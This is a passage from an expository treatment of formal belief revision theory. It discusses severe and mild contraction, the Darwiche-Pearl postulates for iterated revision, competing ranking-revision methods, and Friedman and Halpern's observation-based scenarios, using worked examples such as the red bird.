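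The table shows what Lena still believes under severe withdrawal and two other operations. The "smallest withdrawal" keeps only the consequences of p that AGM contraction would keep. Rott and Pagnucco include it as a limiting case and find it counterintuitive, because everything it keeps is a consequence of the belief the agent wants to give up.

| | After giving up "the library is open" | After giving up "the café is open" |
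|---|---|---|
| AGM contraction | The café is open | The library is open |
| Severe withdrawal | At least one is open | The library is open |
| Smallest withdrawal | At least one is open | At least one is open |
| Any of these, after adding the negation of the belief given up | Only the café is open | Only the library is open |

The last row illustrates Makinson's result. (Baltag and colleagues state that severe withdrawal fails the Levi identity. For factual beliefs it does not: the extra worlds it admits are all worlds in which p is true, and adding ¬p removes them again.)

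Severe withdrawal can handle the Cleopatra example. If the reader considers "only a son" and "only a daughter" at least as plausible as "no children", all four worlds become possible after the withdrawal, and learning that she had a child restores neither the belief that she had a son nor the belief that she had a daughter. Another reader may have independent evidence that any children she had were twins, a boy and a girl. That reader considers the worlds with only a son or only a daughter less plausible than childlessness, so they still believe that if she had a child, she had both a son and a daughter. When they learn that she had a child, they rightly conclude that she had both.

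Severe withdrawal has a drawback called Expulsiveness. For any two beliefs that are not logical truths, giving up at least one of them means losing the other. This follows from the definition, because q survives the loss of p only if p < q, and p survives the loss of q only if q < p, and these cannot both be true. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a scholar believes that her car is parked in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief and keep the other. Under severe withdrawal, if she is surer about Shakespeare than about the car, giving up her belief about Shakespeare also makes her lose her belief about the car.

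Rott and Pagnucco call this a "bitter pill". Baltag and colleagues regard it as the strongest objection to severe withdrawal. They blame the assumption that the agent can compare any two worlds in plausibility, and they suggest studying the operation without it. On their reading, each sphere of worlds is a piece of evidence, and severe withdrawal removes all the evidence for p. Since the spheres are nested, each piece must imply all the weaker ones, but the scholar's evidence about her car and her evidence about Shakespeare are hardly related in this way. Dropping the comparability assumption would also change revision, because the full set of AGM revision postulates depends on it.

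Fermé, Garapa and Nayak (2024) study "ring withdrawals", which keep no less than severe withdrawal and no more than AGM contraction. They cite Lindström and Rabinowicz's view that a reasonable contraction should lie between the two.

### Levi's mild contraction

Levi reached the same operation from the opposite direction, by minimising loss. Levi (2004), *Mild contraction*, measures loss by the *value* of the lost information to the agent's inquiry, and some information has none. This widens the choice of possible results. A remainder and a "saturatable" set, Levi's alternative, each admit exactly one world in which p is false, but a saturatable set can also admit any number of new worlds in which p is true, while a remainder admits none.

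Fermé and Hansson point out that an unrestricted choice among saturatable sets lets an agent keep only the logical truths whenever it gives up a belief, so the choice needs a restriction. Levi restricts it with a measure on which the intersection of several belief sets is as valuable as the least valuable of them. Once the agent has admitted the world in which p is false that loses the least value, it can admit every world that loses no more than that one without any further loss. It then admits all of them, for the same reason that AGM keeps only what tied options share.

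Arló-Costa and Levi, in *A Complete Characterization of a Notion of Contraction Based on Information-Value*, prove that this "mild contraction" satisfies exactly the postulates of severe withdrawal. The names differ because Rott and Pagnucco count lost beliefs, while Levi measures lost informational value.

Mild contraction is therefore expulsive too. Arló-Costa and Levi reply that an agent contracts to solve a particular problem, and that its options include only potential answers to that problem. The authorship of *The Tempest* and the position of a car belong to different inquiries, so the example does not arise. This reply works for the scholar as long as she deals with one question at a time, but it does not help Lena if she wants to know which places are open. The library and the café then both belong to her inquiry, and she still cannot give up her belief about the library without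 losing her belief about the café.

### Choosing among whole belief sets

Hansson's descriptor revision, set out in a 2017 book, starts from a collection of belief sets that the agent could end up with, instead of building a result from remainders or worlds. It describes each change by a condition on the outcome. If 𝔅p means that the agent believes p, revision by p is K∘𝔅p and contraction by p is K∘¬𝔅p. A choice function then picks from the collection a belief set that meets the condition, presumably the closest one.

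Recovery does not hold in general. The reader of the novel may first give up all opinions about Cleopatra's children, then come to believe that she had a child and nothing more about them. Neither step has to preserve the conditional. The condition ¬𝔅p also allows the new belief set to include beliefs that are not in K, so the reader could come to believe that the book is a novel, as the objection to Inclusion required.

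The theorist now has to say which belief sets are possible outcomes and how the agent chooses among them. If the closest of these sets without s∨d is "both or neither", the old problem returns. Also, AGM contraction "is not reconstructible as a descriptor operation", according to the title of a Hansson paper announced in KTH's *New article* (2017), so descriptor revision is not just a more general version of it.

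The Stanford Encyclopedia, in its revision of July 2026, still calls the construction of a plausible contraction for belief sets without Recovery "an open issue". The example of the two readers who disagree about the twins suggests why it is hard to settle. Both may start with the belief set Cn(s, d) and give up s∨d, but only one should keep "if she had a child, she had a son". A theory that works with belief sets has to represent that difference with something other than the belief set. Severe withdrawal uses orderings, but these also connect unrelated beliefs, such as those about the car and *The Tempest*.

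## Saying what carries over from one revision to the next

The two readers of the novel share a belief set, but only one of them should conclude, on learning that there is a child, that there are twins. The same difficulty arises after an agent's first revision, because AGM gives the agent a new belief set but no new ordering. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, point out that wherever ∗ occurs more than once in an AGM postulate, the same belief set stands to its left. The postulates therefore relate revisions of a single belief set by different inputs, but never revisions of different belief sets.

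When each new input is compatible with what the agent has come to believe, the AGM postulates make (K∗p)∗q equal to K∗(p∧q), so revising twice gives the same result as revising once by both inputs. But suppose someone hears that the library is open, then that the café is open, and then that the library is closed after all. The postulates require this person to accept the last report and stay consistent, but allow them to keep their belief about the café, drop it, or conclude that the café has closed too.

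### Four postulates for repeated revision

Darwiche and Pearl (1997) argue in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* that AGM is too weak to preserve an agent's conditional beliefs through a sequence of observations, so they add four postulates. In the version below, E is a belief state and Bel(E) is its belief set.

| | Condition | What it means for a ranking when p arrives |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If q entails p, then Bel((E∗p)∗q) = Bel(E∗q) | The order among worlds where p is true stays the same. |
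| DP2 | If q entails ¬p, then Bel((E∗p)∗q) = Bel(E∗q) | The order among worlds where p is false stays the same. |
| DP3 | If p ∈ Bel(E∗q), then p ∈ Bel((E∗p)∗q) | A p-world that was more plausible than a ¬p-world remains so. |
| DP4 | If ¬p ∉ Bel(E∗q), then ¬p ∉ Bel((E∗p)∗q) | A p-world that was at least as plausible as a ¬p-world remains so. |

Under DP1, someone who learns that the car was red and then that it was a red Fiat has the same beliefs immediately afterwards as if they had learned only that it was a red Fiat. Under DP2, someone who hears that the café is open and then that it is closed ends up believing what they would have believed on hearing only the second report. For DP3, suppose that hearing the library is closed would convince Lena that the café is open. If she first hears that the café is open and then that the library is closed, she must still believe that the café is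 open. Under DP4, if the second report alone would not lead someone to reject the first, they must not reject the first after hearing both in order.

The right-hand column follows by the same method that recovered a ranking from an agent's revisions. If q is true in exactly two worlds, and p is false in both, then q entails ¬p. DP2 therefore requires revision by q to give the same result whether or not the agent has first learnt p. That result shows how the agent orders the two worlds, so learning p cannot change their order. Learning p may move the p-worlds forward relative to the ¬p-worlds, but it cannot reorder the worlds within either group. The postulates do not specify how far the p-worlds move.

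### How DP2 contradicts AGM

Darwiche and Pearl first published the postulates in 1994, using a belief set K in place of the table's E. In that form, DP2 contradicts Inclusion and Vacuity. Let p be "the library is open" and q "the café is open". Ann has no opinions, so her belief set is Cn(∅). Ben believes only that at least one of the two is open, so his belief set is Cn(p∨q).

1. Both learn p. It is compatible with what each of them believes, so by Inclusion and Vacuity they simply add it. Since p∨q follows from p, both now have the belief set Cn(p).
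2. Both then learn ¬p. They have the same belief set and receive the same input, so they must end with the same result, Cn(p)∗¬p.
3. By DP2, that result is also what each would have believed on learning ¬p at the start. So Cn(∅)∗¬p = Cn(p∨q)∗¬p.
4. But ¬p was compatible with both original belief sets. By Inclusion and Vacuity, Ann would have had Cn(¬p) and Ben Cn(¬p, q). Only Ben would have believed that the café is open, which is a contradiction.

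Freund and Lehmann's own proof begins with a contradictory input, which gives every agent the inconsistent belief set. The next input is a logical truth, and DP2 then requires each agent to recover its original beliefs, although nothing in the inconsistent set distinguishes one agent from another. Banning contradictory inputs could answer that proof, but it does not help with Ann and Ben, because each input they receive is consistent.

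Of the four postulates, DP2 also does the most to stop an agent from forgetting. Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, prove that the forgetful operation, which keeps only the input's consequences when the input contradicts K, satisfies DP1, DP3 and DP4 but not DP2. If Ben used this operation, he would lose his belief that one of the two is open when he heard that the library is closed after all.

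### Moving to belief states

Step 2 of the proof relies on the notation K∗p, not on any of the eight postulates. This notation makes the result depend only on the belief set and the input. If revision acts on belief states, the step fails. Suppose Ben ranks "neither is open" below the other three worlds and Ann ranks all four equally. After both learn p, DP2 preserves this difference among the worlds where the library is closed, so Ben still ranks "only the café" ahead of "neither" and Ann still ranks them equally. They share the belief set Cn(p) but have different states, so they can respond differently to ¬p.

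Darwiche and Pearl adopted this solution in 1997 and reworded the AGM postulates to match. Freund and Lehmann had refuted only one reading of DP2.

*Conflicts between Relevance-Sensitive and Iterated Belief Revision* credits a second solution to Nayak, Pagnucco and Peppas. This solution keeps belief sets but lets the revision function change whenever evidence arrives, so that Ann and Ben end with the same K and different functions. Jin and Thielscher find this sound but confusing, like an algorithm that rewrites itself after each run. Freund and Lehmann regard it as a departure from AGM, because they take AGM to fix an agent's method of revision. They conclude that AGM is the wrong framework for studying repeated revision.

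The move to belief states left two problems unsolved. One concerns Extensionality, which Darwiche and Pearl reworded to require that equivalent inputs to the same state give the same belief set. Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, show that this is too weak. An agent could respond to p and to ¬¬p with the same belief set but different rankings, and its beliefs after the next input would then depend on which of the two it had received. They therefore require equivalent inputs to give the same ranking.

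Darwiche and Pearl also never define a belief state. In *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, Aravanis, Peppas and Williams prove that a ranking, the obvious candidate, is not enough to represent every policy the postulates allow. In their example, an agent learns ¬a and then a, which returns it to its original ranking. When it learns ¬a again, it adopts a different ranking from the first time. All four postulates permit this, but an agent whose state is only a ranking cannot do it. Someone who has heard a report withdrawn might well be more cautious when it returns, so identifying states with rankings excludes a policy that could be reasonable.

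### Rules for the next ranking

The DP postulates restrict the new ranking without determining it. Several authors have proposed rules that do.

Craig Boutilier's natural revision (1993) puts the most plausible p-worlds first and leaves all the other worlds in their old order. No method that obeys the AGM postulates changes the ranking less, which is Boutilier's argument for it. Friedman and Halpern object that he never describes a situation in which an agent should revise this way. They also show that if each input is compatible with the agent's beliefs until one arrives that is not, the agent then behaves as if it had never received the earlier input that first ruled out the new one, or any input between the two.

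Spohn's conditioning uses numerical ranks. The agent accepts p with a chosen firmness n, and each world w receives a new rank:

- κ(w) − κ(p), if p is true in w
- κ(w) − κ(¬p) + n, if p is false in w

Here κ(p) is the rank of the most plausible p-world. Rank differences within each group stay the same, so DP1 and DP2 hold. Friedman and Halpern describe Darwiche and Pearl's operator as setting n to 1 when the agent does not yet believe p, and changing nothing when the agent already does. They find the choice of 1 ad hoc, since nothing in the theory explains why an agent should believe new information as weakly as possible.

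Abhaya Nayak's lexicographic revision (1994) goes to the other extreme and puts every p-world ahead of every ¬p-world, keeping the old order within each group. According to Booth and Meyer, it rests on the idea that more recent information is always better. Jin and Thielscher think it suits only an agent with full confidence in its latest evidence, which partly describes the scenario in which the method applies.

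Freund and Lehmann keep belief sets and add one postulate to AGM:

*If ¬p ∈ K, then K∗p = K⊥∗p, where K⊥ is the inconsistent belief set.*

So when an input contradicts K, the result does not depend on K at all. Freund and Lehmann admit that readers may dislike this at first, but they describe an agent for whom it makes sense. The agent has a fixed stock of assumptions about what normally goes with what. When p contradicts its beliefs, it discards them and adopts p together with everything it takes to be normal when p is true. For example, suppose someone believes that it will rain in Paris and in Orléans, then learns that the sky over Paris is cloudless. If they assume that it does not normally rain in Orléans when Paris is cloudless, they should stop expecting rain in either city. Freund and Lehmann compare these assumptions to a physicist's methodological principles, which one experiment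 will not change. They grant that the assumptions must themselves come from experience, but leave that slower process to another theory.

They also use DP2 to argue for the rule. If an agent could first revise by a contradiction, DP2 would make K∗q equal to K⊥∗q for every K, and their rule keeps this equation in the cases where AGM allows it. This argument is only as strong as the assumption that an agent can learn a contradiction. The scenario supports the rule better because it does not need that assumption.

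### The red bird

Darwiche and Pearl's best-known example tests these rules. We see a strange animal that appears to be a bird. As it comes closer, we see that it is red. Then an expert examines it and tells us that it is not a bird. Most people would still believe that it is red, since the expert said nothing about its colour.

Suppose that all four combinations of bird and red start at rank 0. After learning "bird", each ranking method below leaves the two combinations with bird at 0 and puts the other two at 1. The methods produce different rankings after then learning "red".

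| World | After "bird" | Then "red": natural | Then "red": conditioning, firmness 1 | Then "red": lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bird | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird, not red | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red, not a bird | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Belief about colour after "not a bird"** | | None | Red | Red |

To answer the expert, we compare the third and fourth rows. When we learned that the animal was red, natural revision moved only the world with the red bird, so the two worlds without a bird are still tied and we stop believing that the animal is red. Conditioning raised the rank of every world in which the animal is not red, including the one where it is not a bird, so we still believe it is red. Freund and Lehmann's rule also makes us lose this belief, unless we assume that animals other than birds are normally red.

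Darwiche and Pearl reject natural revision even though it satisfies all four DP postulates. Friedman and Halpern take this to show that the postulates do not capture all of Darwiche and Pearl's intuitions. They doubt that adding postulates would fix this, and would rather make the scenario explicit.

### Independence

Jin and Thielscher explain what the DP postulates lack. When we see that the animal is red, we should acquire a new conditional belief: if it turns out not to be a bird, it is red. DP1 to DP4 require an agent to preserve certain conditionals, and DP4 forbids it to acquire certain others, but none of them requires it to acquire any. Under natural revision, our belief about the colour therefore comes to depend on our belief that the animal is a bird, although we had no reason to connect them. Jin and Thielscher propose a postulate that they call Independence:

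*If ¬p ∉ Bel(E∗q), then p ∈ Bel((E∗p)∗q).*

If learning q alone would leave p open, then an agent that learns p and afterwards q must keep p. For rankings, this means that a p-world which was at least as plausible as a ¬p-world becomes strictly more plausible when p arrives. Independence implies DP3 and DP4 and excludes natural revision. Booth and Meyer arrived at the same postulate separately. (They report that Darwiche and Pearl's operator satisfies it. The version described above does not, because it leaves ties in place when the agent already believes p. A version that adds 1 to the rank of every ¬p-world in all cases does.)

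Jin and Thielscher's own method works like that version, but adds any chosen number m instead of 1. Two reports of p therefore make the agent surer of p than one report does. Jin and Thielscher recommend this when information comes from several independent sources. Like Spohn's conditioning, the method always makes the agent believe p, however firmly it believed ¬p before.

Independence assumes that an error in one observation gives no reason to doubt another. Suppose we judged both the shape and the colour through the same old binoculars. The expert's verdict now suggests that the binoculars are poor, so we may reasonably stop believing that the animal is red. Independence forbids this, because "not a bird" on its own would have left the colour open. The postulate is reasonable when its assumption holds, but we cannot tell from the sentences "bird" and "red" whether it does.

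### Recent information against firm beliefs

Booth and Meyer call a method admissible if it satisfies DP1, DP2, Independence and the reworded AGM postulates. Among admissible methods, lexicographic revision changes the ranking most, and their restrained revision changes it least. *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (2018) describes restrained revision as putting the most plausible p-worlds first. Among the remaining worlds, it keeps every strict preference and breaks each tie between a p-world and a ¬p-world in favour of p. Restrained revision also keeps the belief that the animal is red.

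The two methods give different results when three pieces of information conflict although any two of them are compatible. In an example from Darwiche and Pearl, we believe that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder. We then get persuasive evidence that John did it, followed by persuasive evidence that Mary did. Darwiche and Pearl think we should conclude that both were involved, and lexicographic revision gives this result. Restrained revision keeps the belief that there was only one murderer, so it implies that Mary did it and John did not.

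Booth and Meyer reply with a case of the same form. In a wildlife park, we see that an animal is red. A person next to us, who knows the area, tells us that if it is red, it is a bird. Then the animal comes closer and is clearly not a bird. Lexicographic revision keeps the conditional and makes us give up the belief that the animal is red, while restrained revision keeps that belief. Jin and Thielscher add the story of Alice, whose parents taught her that liars are not good people. She decides after a first date that Bob is good, and then learns from a reliable friend that he has lied. Lexicographic revision requires her to abandon what her parents taught her and keep believing that Bob is good.

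The murder case and the wildlife park case have the same form, so no rule that considers only form and order of arrival can give the favoured answer in both. The cases differ in how firm the original belief was compared with the evidence that came next. Conditioning can represent this difference if n, the firmness with which we accept the new evidence, can vary. Suppose we believe with firmness m that there was exactly one murderer, and accept the evidence against John with firmness n.

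| World | At first | After the evidence against John |
|---|---|---|
| Only John did it | 0 | 0 |
| Only Mary did it | 0 | n |
| Both did it | m | m |
| Neither did it | m | m + n |

When the evidence against Mary arrives, we compare the second and third rows. If n is greater than m, we conclude that both did it. If m is greater, we conclude that only Mary did, and if they are equal, we have no opinion about John. The same comparison decides the wildlife park case, with m for what we saw and n for what the stranger told us. Darwiche and Pearl's operator fixes n at 1, and m is at least 1 for anything we believe, so n is never greater than m. Their operator therefore never yields the answer they favour in the murder case, that both did it.

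Booth and Meyer accept that no one method suits every case, and propose looking for a principled way to choose a method in each context. But the context has to include how reliable each source is, and a theory that includes this information may no longer need a separate method for each case.

### Lehmann's sequences

Lehmann's 1995 theory takes the whole sequence of inputs as the belief state. In his postulates, σ and ρ are sequences of consistent inputs, σ·p is σ followed by p, and Bel(σ) is what the agent believes after σ.

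| | Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | Bel(σ) is a consistent belief set | Closure and Consistency |
| I2 | p ∈ Bel(σ·p) | Success |
| I3 | If q ∈ Bel(σ·p), then p→q ∈ Bel(σ) | Inclusion |
| I4 | If p ∈ Bel(σ), then Bel(σ·p·ρ) = Bel(σ·ρ) | An input the agent already believed never makes any difference. |
| I5 | If q entails p, then Bel(σ·p·q·ρ) = Bel(σ·q·ρ) | An input makes no difference if a more specific one follows it. |
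| I6 | If ¬q ∉ Bel(σ·p), then Bel(σ·p·q·ρ) = Bel(σ·p·(p∧q)·ρ) | If q is compatible with what the agent believes after p, learning q has the same effect as learning p∧q. |
| I7 | Bel(σ·¬p·p) ⊆ Bel(σ)+p | Learning ¬p and then p yields nothing beyond adding p to the original beliefs. |

I4, I5 and I6 contain ρ, so they apply to all the agent's later beliefs. DP1 resembles I5 but covers only the agent's beliefs immediately after q. The extra strength makes the postulates easier to violate. I4, for instance, fails if hearing p again makes the agent surer of it.

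Together, the postulates also make an agent that starts with no opinions forget the colour of the bird:

1. By I6, "bird" followed by "red" has the same effect from then on as "bird" followed by "red bird". By I5, that has the same effect as "red bird" alone.
2. In the same way, "it is a bird exactly if it is red" followed by "bird" has the same effect as "red bird" alone.
3. So the agent that learns "bird", "red" and "not a bird" must believe the same as one that learns "a bird exactly if red", "bird" and "not a bird".
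4. By I7 and I3, everything the latter agent believes follows from "a bird exactly if red" and "not a bird". These imply that the animal is *not* red, so the agent cannot consistently believe that it is.

Most of the problem comes from I6. AGM already implies that revising by "bird" and then "red" leads to the same belief set as revising by "bird" and then "red bird". I6 makes the two sequences equivalent under all later revisions too, so the agent cannot use the fact that the colour arrived as a separate observation. Recording every input in the belief state is of little use if the agent must ignore how the inputs were divided.

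Lehmann proved that his postulates describe agents with a fixed series of ever larger sets of worlds. When an input contradicts such an agent's beliefs, the agent keeps its current set if that set contains a world where the input is true, and otherwise moves to a larger set that does. It never moves back to a smaller set. Jin and Thielscher object that this series comes from outside the agent's beliefs and that nobody explains how to interpret it. They cite Rott's verdict that it embodies a "bad philosophy".

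### One message or two

How an agent divides its information also matters for DP2. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez use the example of an electric circuit with an adder and a multiplier. We know nothing about it, then learn that both components work, and then that the adder does not. We have no reason to stop believing that the multiplier works. But "the adder does not work" contradicts "both work", so DP2 requires us to believe only what we would have believed without the first message. (Robert Stalnaker has another counterexample to DP2, about coins.)

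Jin and Thielscher defend DP2 by treating "both work" as a single piece of information, which fails as a whole if any part of it is false. If we had learnt about the components one at a time, Independence would preserve our belief about the multiplier. This defence is fair if one technician tested the circuit as a unit and reported that it passed, but poor if the technician tested each component and put both results in one sentence. So a scenario for DP2 has to specify what counts as one input, much as a belief base depends on what counts as one item. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* argues that the axiom of recovery, another disputed postulate, captures the intuitions behind DP2.

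Dividing information into parts also brings the DP postulates into conflict with Parikh's relevance condition, which requires revision to keep beliefs about subjects the input does not concern. Suppose someone believes that the library and the café are open. They learn that the library is closed and the café is open, and then that the café is closed.

- By the relevance condition, the last report concerns only the café, so they must go on believing that the library is closed.
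- By DP2, the last report contradicts the one before it, so they must believe what they would have believed without that earlier report. They would then have gone from "both open" to "the café is closed", and the relevance condition would have made them keep the belief that the library is open.

Peppas and colleagues first proved that the relevance condition conflicts with each of the four DP postulates, using a belief set in a language with three atomic sentences. Aravanis and colleagues extended the result to every finite language and to any belief set that splits into separate subjects. They showed that some rankings lead to a contradiction for DP1, DP3 and DP4, and that every ranking does for DP2. Darwiche and Pearl's form of conditioning also conflicts with relevance, and so does Independence, because Independence implies DP3 and DP4.

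The DP postulates and the relevance condition conflict because they base the next ranking on different things. The DP postulates allow only limited changes to the old ranking. The relevance condition ranks worlds by the agent's *present* beliefs, making a world less plausible as it departs from them on more subjects. In the example, "neither is open" starts out less plausible than "only the library is open" because it departs from the original beliefs on two subjects instead of one. Once the person believes that only the café is open, the relevance condition requires the opposite order, but DP2 forbids the switch.

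Mukesh Dalal's revision operator, which ranks worlds by how many atomic sentences would have to change, obeys the relevance condition and therefore violates the DP postulates. The case of Ann and Ben also shows that it violates DP2, because it derives its ranking from the belief set alone. Aravanis and colleagues think any comprehensive theory must combine relevance with repeated revision, either by weakening some of these postulates or by starting again.

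## Deriving postulates from a scenario: observations as knowledge

The postulates for repeated revision conflict partly because they were designed for different agents. Another approach is to describe a single agent completely and then prove which postulates hold for it. Friedman and Halpern do this for an agent whose observations are always true and who never doubts them afterwards.

### Runs, states and a prior ranking

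Their framework comes from computer science, where Halpern and Ronald Fagin used it to describe what the parts of a distributed system know. Time passes in steps, and at each step both the environment and the agent are in some state. A run is one complete history, which gives both states at every step. A system is a set of runs, covering everything that could happen. For belief revision, Friedman and Halpern take all the runs that meet three conditions:

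- The environment's state is a possible world, and it never changes.
- The agent's state is the list of its observations so far. The list starts empty and grows by one sentence at each step, so the agent forgets nothing.
- Every observation is true in that world.

In one run, for example, only the café is open. Carl first observes that the library and the café are not both open, then that the café is open. No run contains an observation that the library is open followed by one that it is closed, because both would have to be true of the same unchanging world.

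The agent knows a sentence if it is true in every run in which the agent has the same list. Since the system contains all the runs that meet the conditions, the agent knows exactly what follows from its observations.

The agent's beliefs go beyond what it knows, and they come from a prior ranking of the runs. Every run starts with a finite rank, so the agent rules nothing out. When it observes p, it applies Spohn's conditioning with infinite firmness, so every run in which p is false permanently gets rank ∞. The agent believes whatever is true in all the runs of rank 0.

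In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern illustrate the difference between knowledge and belief with an agent that tests an electric circuit. The agent sets the inputs, reads the outputs, and considers smaller sets of faulty components more plausible. If every test gives the expected output, the agent believes that the circuit has no faults. It does not know this, because a fault may show up only with inputs it has not tried.

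### The AGM postulates and R9′

Each world gets the lowest rank of any run in which it is the actual world. Conditioning on the agent's observations has removed the worlds in which any of them is false and left the others in their original order. If the agent then observes p, it believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible remaining worlds where p is true. By Grove's theorem, this kind of revision satisfies all eight AGM postulates, in their version for belief states, as long as p is compatible with what the agent already knows.

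The system also satisfies a ninth postulate, which Friedman and Halpern call R9′:

*If p∧q is consistent, then Bel((E∗p)∗q) = Bel(E∗(p∧q)).*

On both sides of the equation, the agent ends up with the most plausible worlds in which P, p and q are all true. AGM guarantees the equation only if q is compatible with what the agent believes after learning p. R9′ requires it even when q contradicts those beliefs, provided q does not contradict p itself. Suppose someone expects a strange animal to be a bird but has not observed that it is one. They see that it is red, then learn that it is not a bird. By R9′, they must believe what they would have believed on learning "red and not a bird" in one step, so they cannot forget the colour. Natural revision can make them forget it, so it violates R9′.

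Friedman and Halpern also prove a converse. If a rule assigns a belief set to each list of observations, starts from consistent beliefs and satisfies the nine postulates, then some system of this kind gives the same beliefs for every list of observations that can all be true together.

In this scenario, an agent's beliefs depend only on the conjunction of its observations, not on their order, their repetition or how they are divided into sentences. Several postulates for repeated revision follow from this. DP1 and Lehmann's I5 hold because, if q entails p, observing p and then q gives the same conjunction as observing q alone. I6 holds for the same reason. DP3, DP4 and Independence hold because they apply only when p and q are compatible with everything observed so far, and an agent that has observed p then knows p.

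DP2 and I7, by contrast, hold only vacuously, because both concern an agent that learns something and then learns something incompatible with it, which never happens here. Any other postulate about such sequences, however absurd, would hold for the same reason.

DP2 is vacuously true in the original model, but it fails when the model is extended to cases where it applies. To state the AGM postulates for every list of sentences, Friedman and Halpern also need to define beliefs for lists whose sentences cannot all be true. They give the agent the beliefs it would have after receiving only the longest consistent ending of the list. Suppose an agent with no initial opinions receives "the café is open", "the library is open" and "the library is closed". The longest consistent ending is the last sentence alone, so the agent loses the belief that the café is open. Without the middle sentence, it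 would have kept that belief. DP2 requires the same beliefs in both cases, so this example violates it.

The scenario also has no counterpart to AGM's revision of the inconsistent belief set by a consistent sentence, which restores consistent beliefs. Friedman and Halpern consider it a defect that AGM allows this recovery. An agent with inconsistent beliefs finds every world completely implausible, but to recover it would need an ordering that makes some worlds more plausible than others.

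### Observing what one already believes

Lehmann's I4 requires that observing something the agent already believes never makes any difference, even later. It fails in Friedman and Halpern's counterexample, which uses the same ranks as Carl's, with p as "the library is open" and q as "the café is open".

| World | Prior rank | Rank after Carl observes that the library is open |
|---|---|---|
| Both open | 0 | 0 |
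| Only the café open | 1 | ∞ |
| Only the library open | 2 | 2 |
| Both closed | 3 | ∞ |

Carl starts out believing that the library and the café are both open. If he then observes that they are not both open, he rules out the first row, and given his prior ranks he concludes that only the café is open. Suppose instead that he first walks past the library and sees that it is open. This changes none of his beliefs about the library and the café, but when he then observes that they are not both open, he concludes that only the library is open.

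His belief set was the same in both cases, so the eight postulates hold for him only in the version for belief states.

A weaker form of I4 still holds: observing p makes no difference if the agent already *knows* p. But in a scenario that separates knowledge from belief, an expected observation can still teach the agent something, because it turns a revisable belief into knowledge, which the agent cannot give up. I4 itself might seem reasonable to someone who does not distinguish knowledge from belief.

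### What an observation may reveal

The derivation has so far conditioned on the sentence the agent observes. In *Part II*, Friedman and Halpern instead condition on the event that the agent observes it, which may be more informative than the sentence itself, even if all observations are true.

Suppose a town's message service sends "the library is open" only when the café is also open and the sun is shining, and sends "the library and the café are open" only when it is raining. Both messages are true whenever they are sent. Someone who understands the service and receives the shorter message concludes that the café is open and the sun is shining. Since these beliefs already include the café being open, Superexpansion and Subexpansion require the longer message to lead to the same beliefs. But someone who understands the service and receives the longer message concludes that it is raining.

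To exclude such cases, Friedman and Halpern assume that observing some sentences affects the agent's comparisons between worlds exactly as learning that they are true would. They call this "quite a strong assumption". The assumption also implies that the agent could observe any consistent sentence, but the circuit tester reads only inputs and outputs and never directly observes that a particular component is faulty. A weaker version requires only that the observations the agent can make carry no extra information. The theorem then covers revision only by sentences the agent can observe.

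Treating observations as knowledge justifies AGM only if the agent also has a prior that can compare any two worlds and its observations reveal nothing beyond their content.

### The postulates in three scenarios

Holding the other assumptions fixed makes it clearer how much depends on the status of observations. In all three scenarios below, the world doesn't change, and the sentences are factual.

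- **Known:** the scenario described above.
- **Accepted:** the agent revises only by sentences it has come to accept, as on Gärdenfors's reading, but it may later accept something incompatible. It has a ranking and moves to the most plausible worlds in which the input is true. The scenario doesn't specify how the rest of the ranking changes.
- **Noisy:** the agent conditions on reports that may be false, in a simple form of the model by Boutilier and colleagues. A report of p adds nothing to the rank of a world in which p is true, and adds a fixed finite number k, at least 1, to the rank of every world in which it is false.

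"Holds" means that the postulate is true for every ranking the agent could start with. "Fails" means that at least one starting ranking gives a counterexample. "Undetermined" means that the answer depends on something the scenario does not specify.

| Postulate | Known | Accepted | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure, Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency, Extensionality, Superexpansion | Holds | Holds | Holds |
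| Success | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Subexpansion | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| R9′ | Holds | Undetermined | Fails |
| DP1 | Holds | Undetermined | Fails |
| DP2 | Vacuous | Undetermined | Fails |
| DP3, DP4, Independence | Holds | Undetermined | Holds |
| I4 | Fails | Undetermined | Fails |
| I5, I6 | Holds | Undetermined | Fails |
| I7 | Vacuous | Undetermined | Holds |

In the "accepted" column, the eight AGM postulates hold because of the ranking, by Grove's theorem. Acceptance alone would justify little besides Success. The remaining entries are undetermined because rules that fit the scenario disagree:

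- **R9′ and Independence.** Lexicographic revision satisfies both, and natural revision violates both. Schwind et al. (2023) describe these two methods as arguably the extremes that the DP postulates allow. They also construct an operator that chooses between the two at random for each possible input, which shows how arbitrary a permitted policy can be.
- **DP1 to DP4.** Natural and lexicographic revision satisfy all four. Dalal's operator, which counts changes in atomic sentences, violates them.
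- **I4.** Natural revision leaves the ranking alone when the agent already believes the input, so I4 holds. Lexicographic revision changes Carl's ranking when he hears again that the library is open, and I4 fails.
- **I5 and I6.** Lehmann's own agents satisfy both. Lexicographic revision violates I5 in the case of the getaway car. If the witnesses report "red" and then "red Fiat", and it turns out not to have been a red Fiat, the agent still believes that it was red. After "red Fiat" alone, it would have no opinion about the colour.
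- **I7.** This follows from DP2 and Inclusion, so natural and lexicographic revision satisfy it. Dalal's operator does not. Suppose someone believes that exactly one of the library and the café is open. On learning that the library is closed, they conclude that the café is open. On learning that the library is open after all, they change as little as possible and conclude that both are open. Adding "the library is open" to their original beliefs would have implied that the café is closed.

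The noisy column needs several short proofs. Closure and Consistency hold because some world always has rank 0, and the agent believes what is true in all worlds of rank 0. Extensionality holds because equivalent sentences are false in the same worlds. If p is compatible with K, the p-worlds of rank 0 stay at 0 and every other world ends up above 0, so the result is K+p, as Inclusion and Vacuity require. If p contradicts K, Inclusion is trivial and Vacuity does not apply. Superexpansion holds because a report of p∧q adds the same amount as a report of p to the rank of each q-world, and at least as much to the rank of every other world. Any q-world that is among the most plausible after a report of p is therefore also among the most plausible after a report of p∧q.

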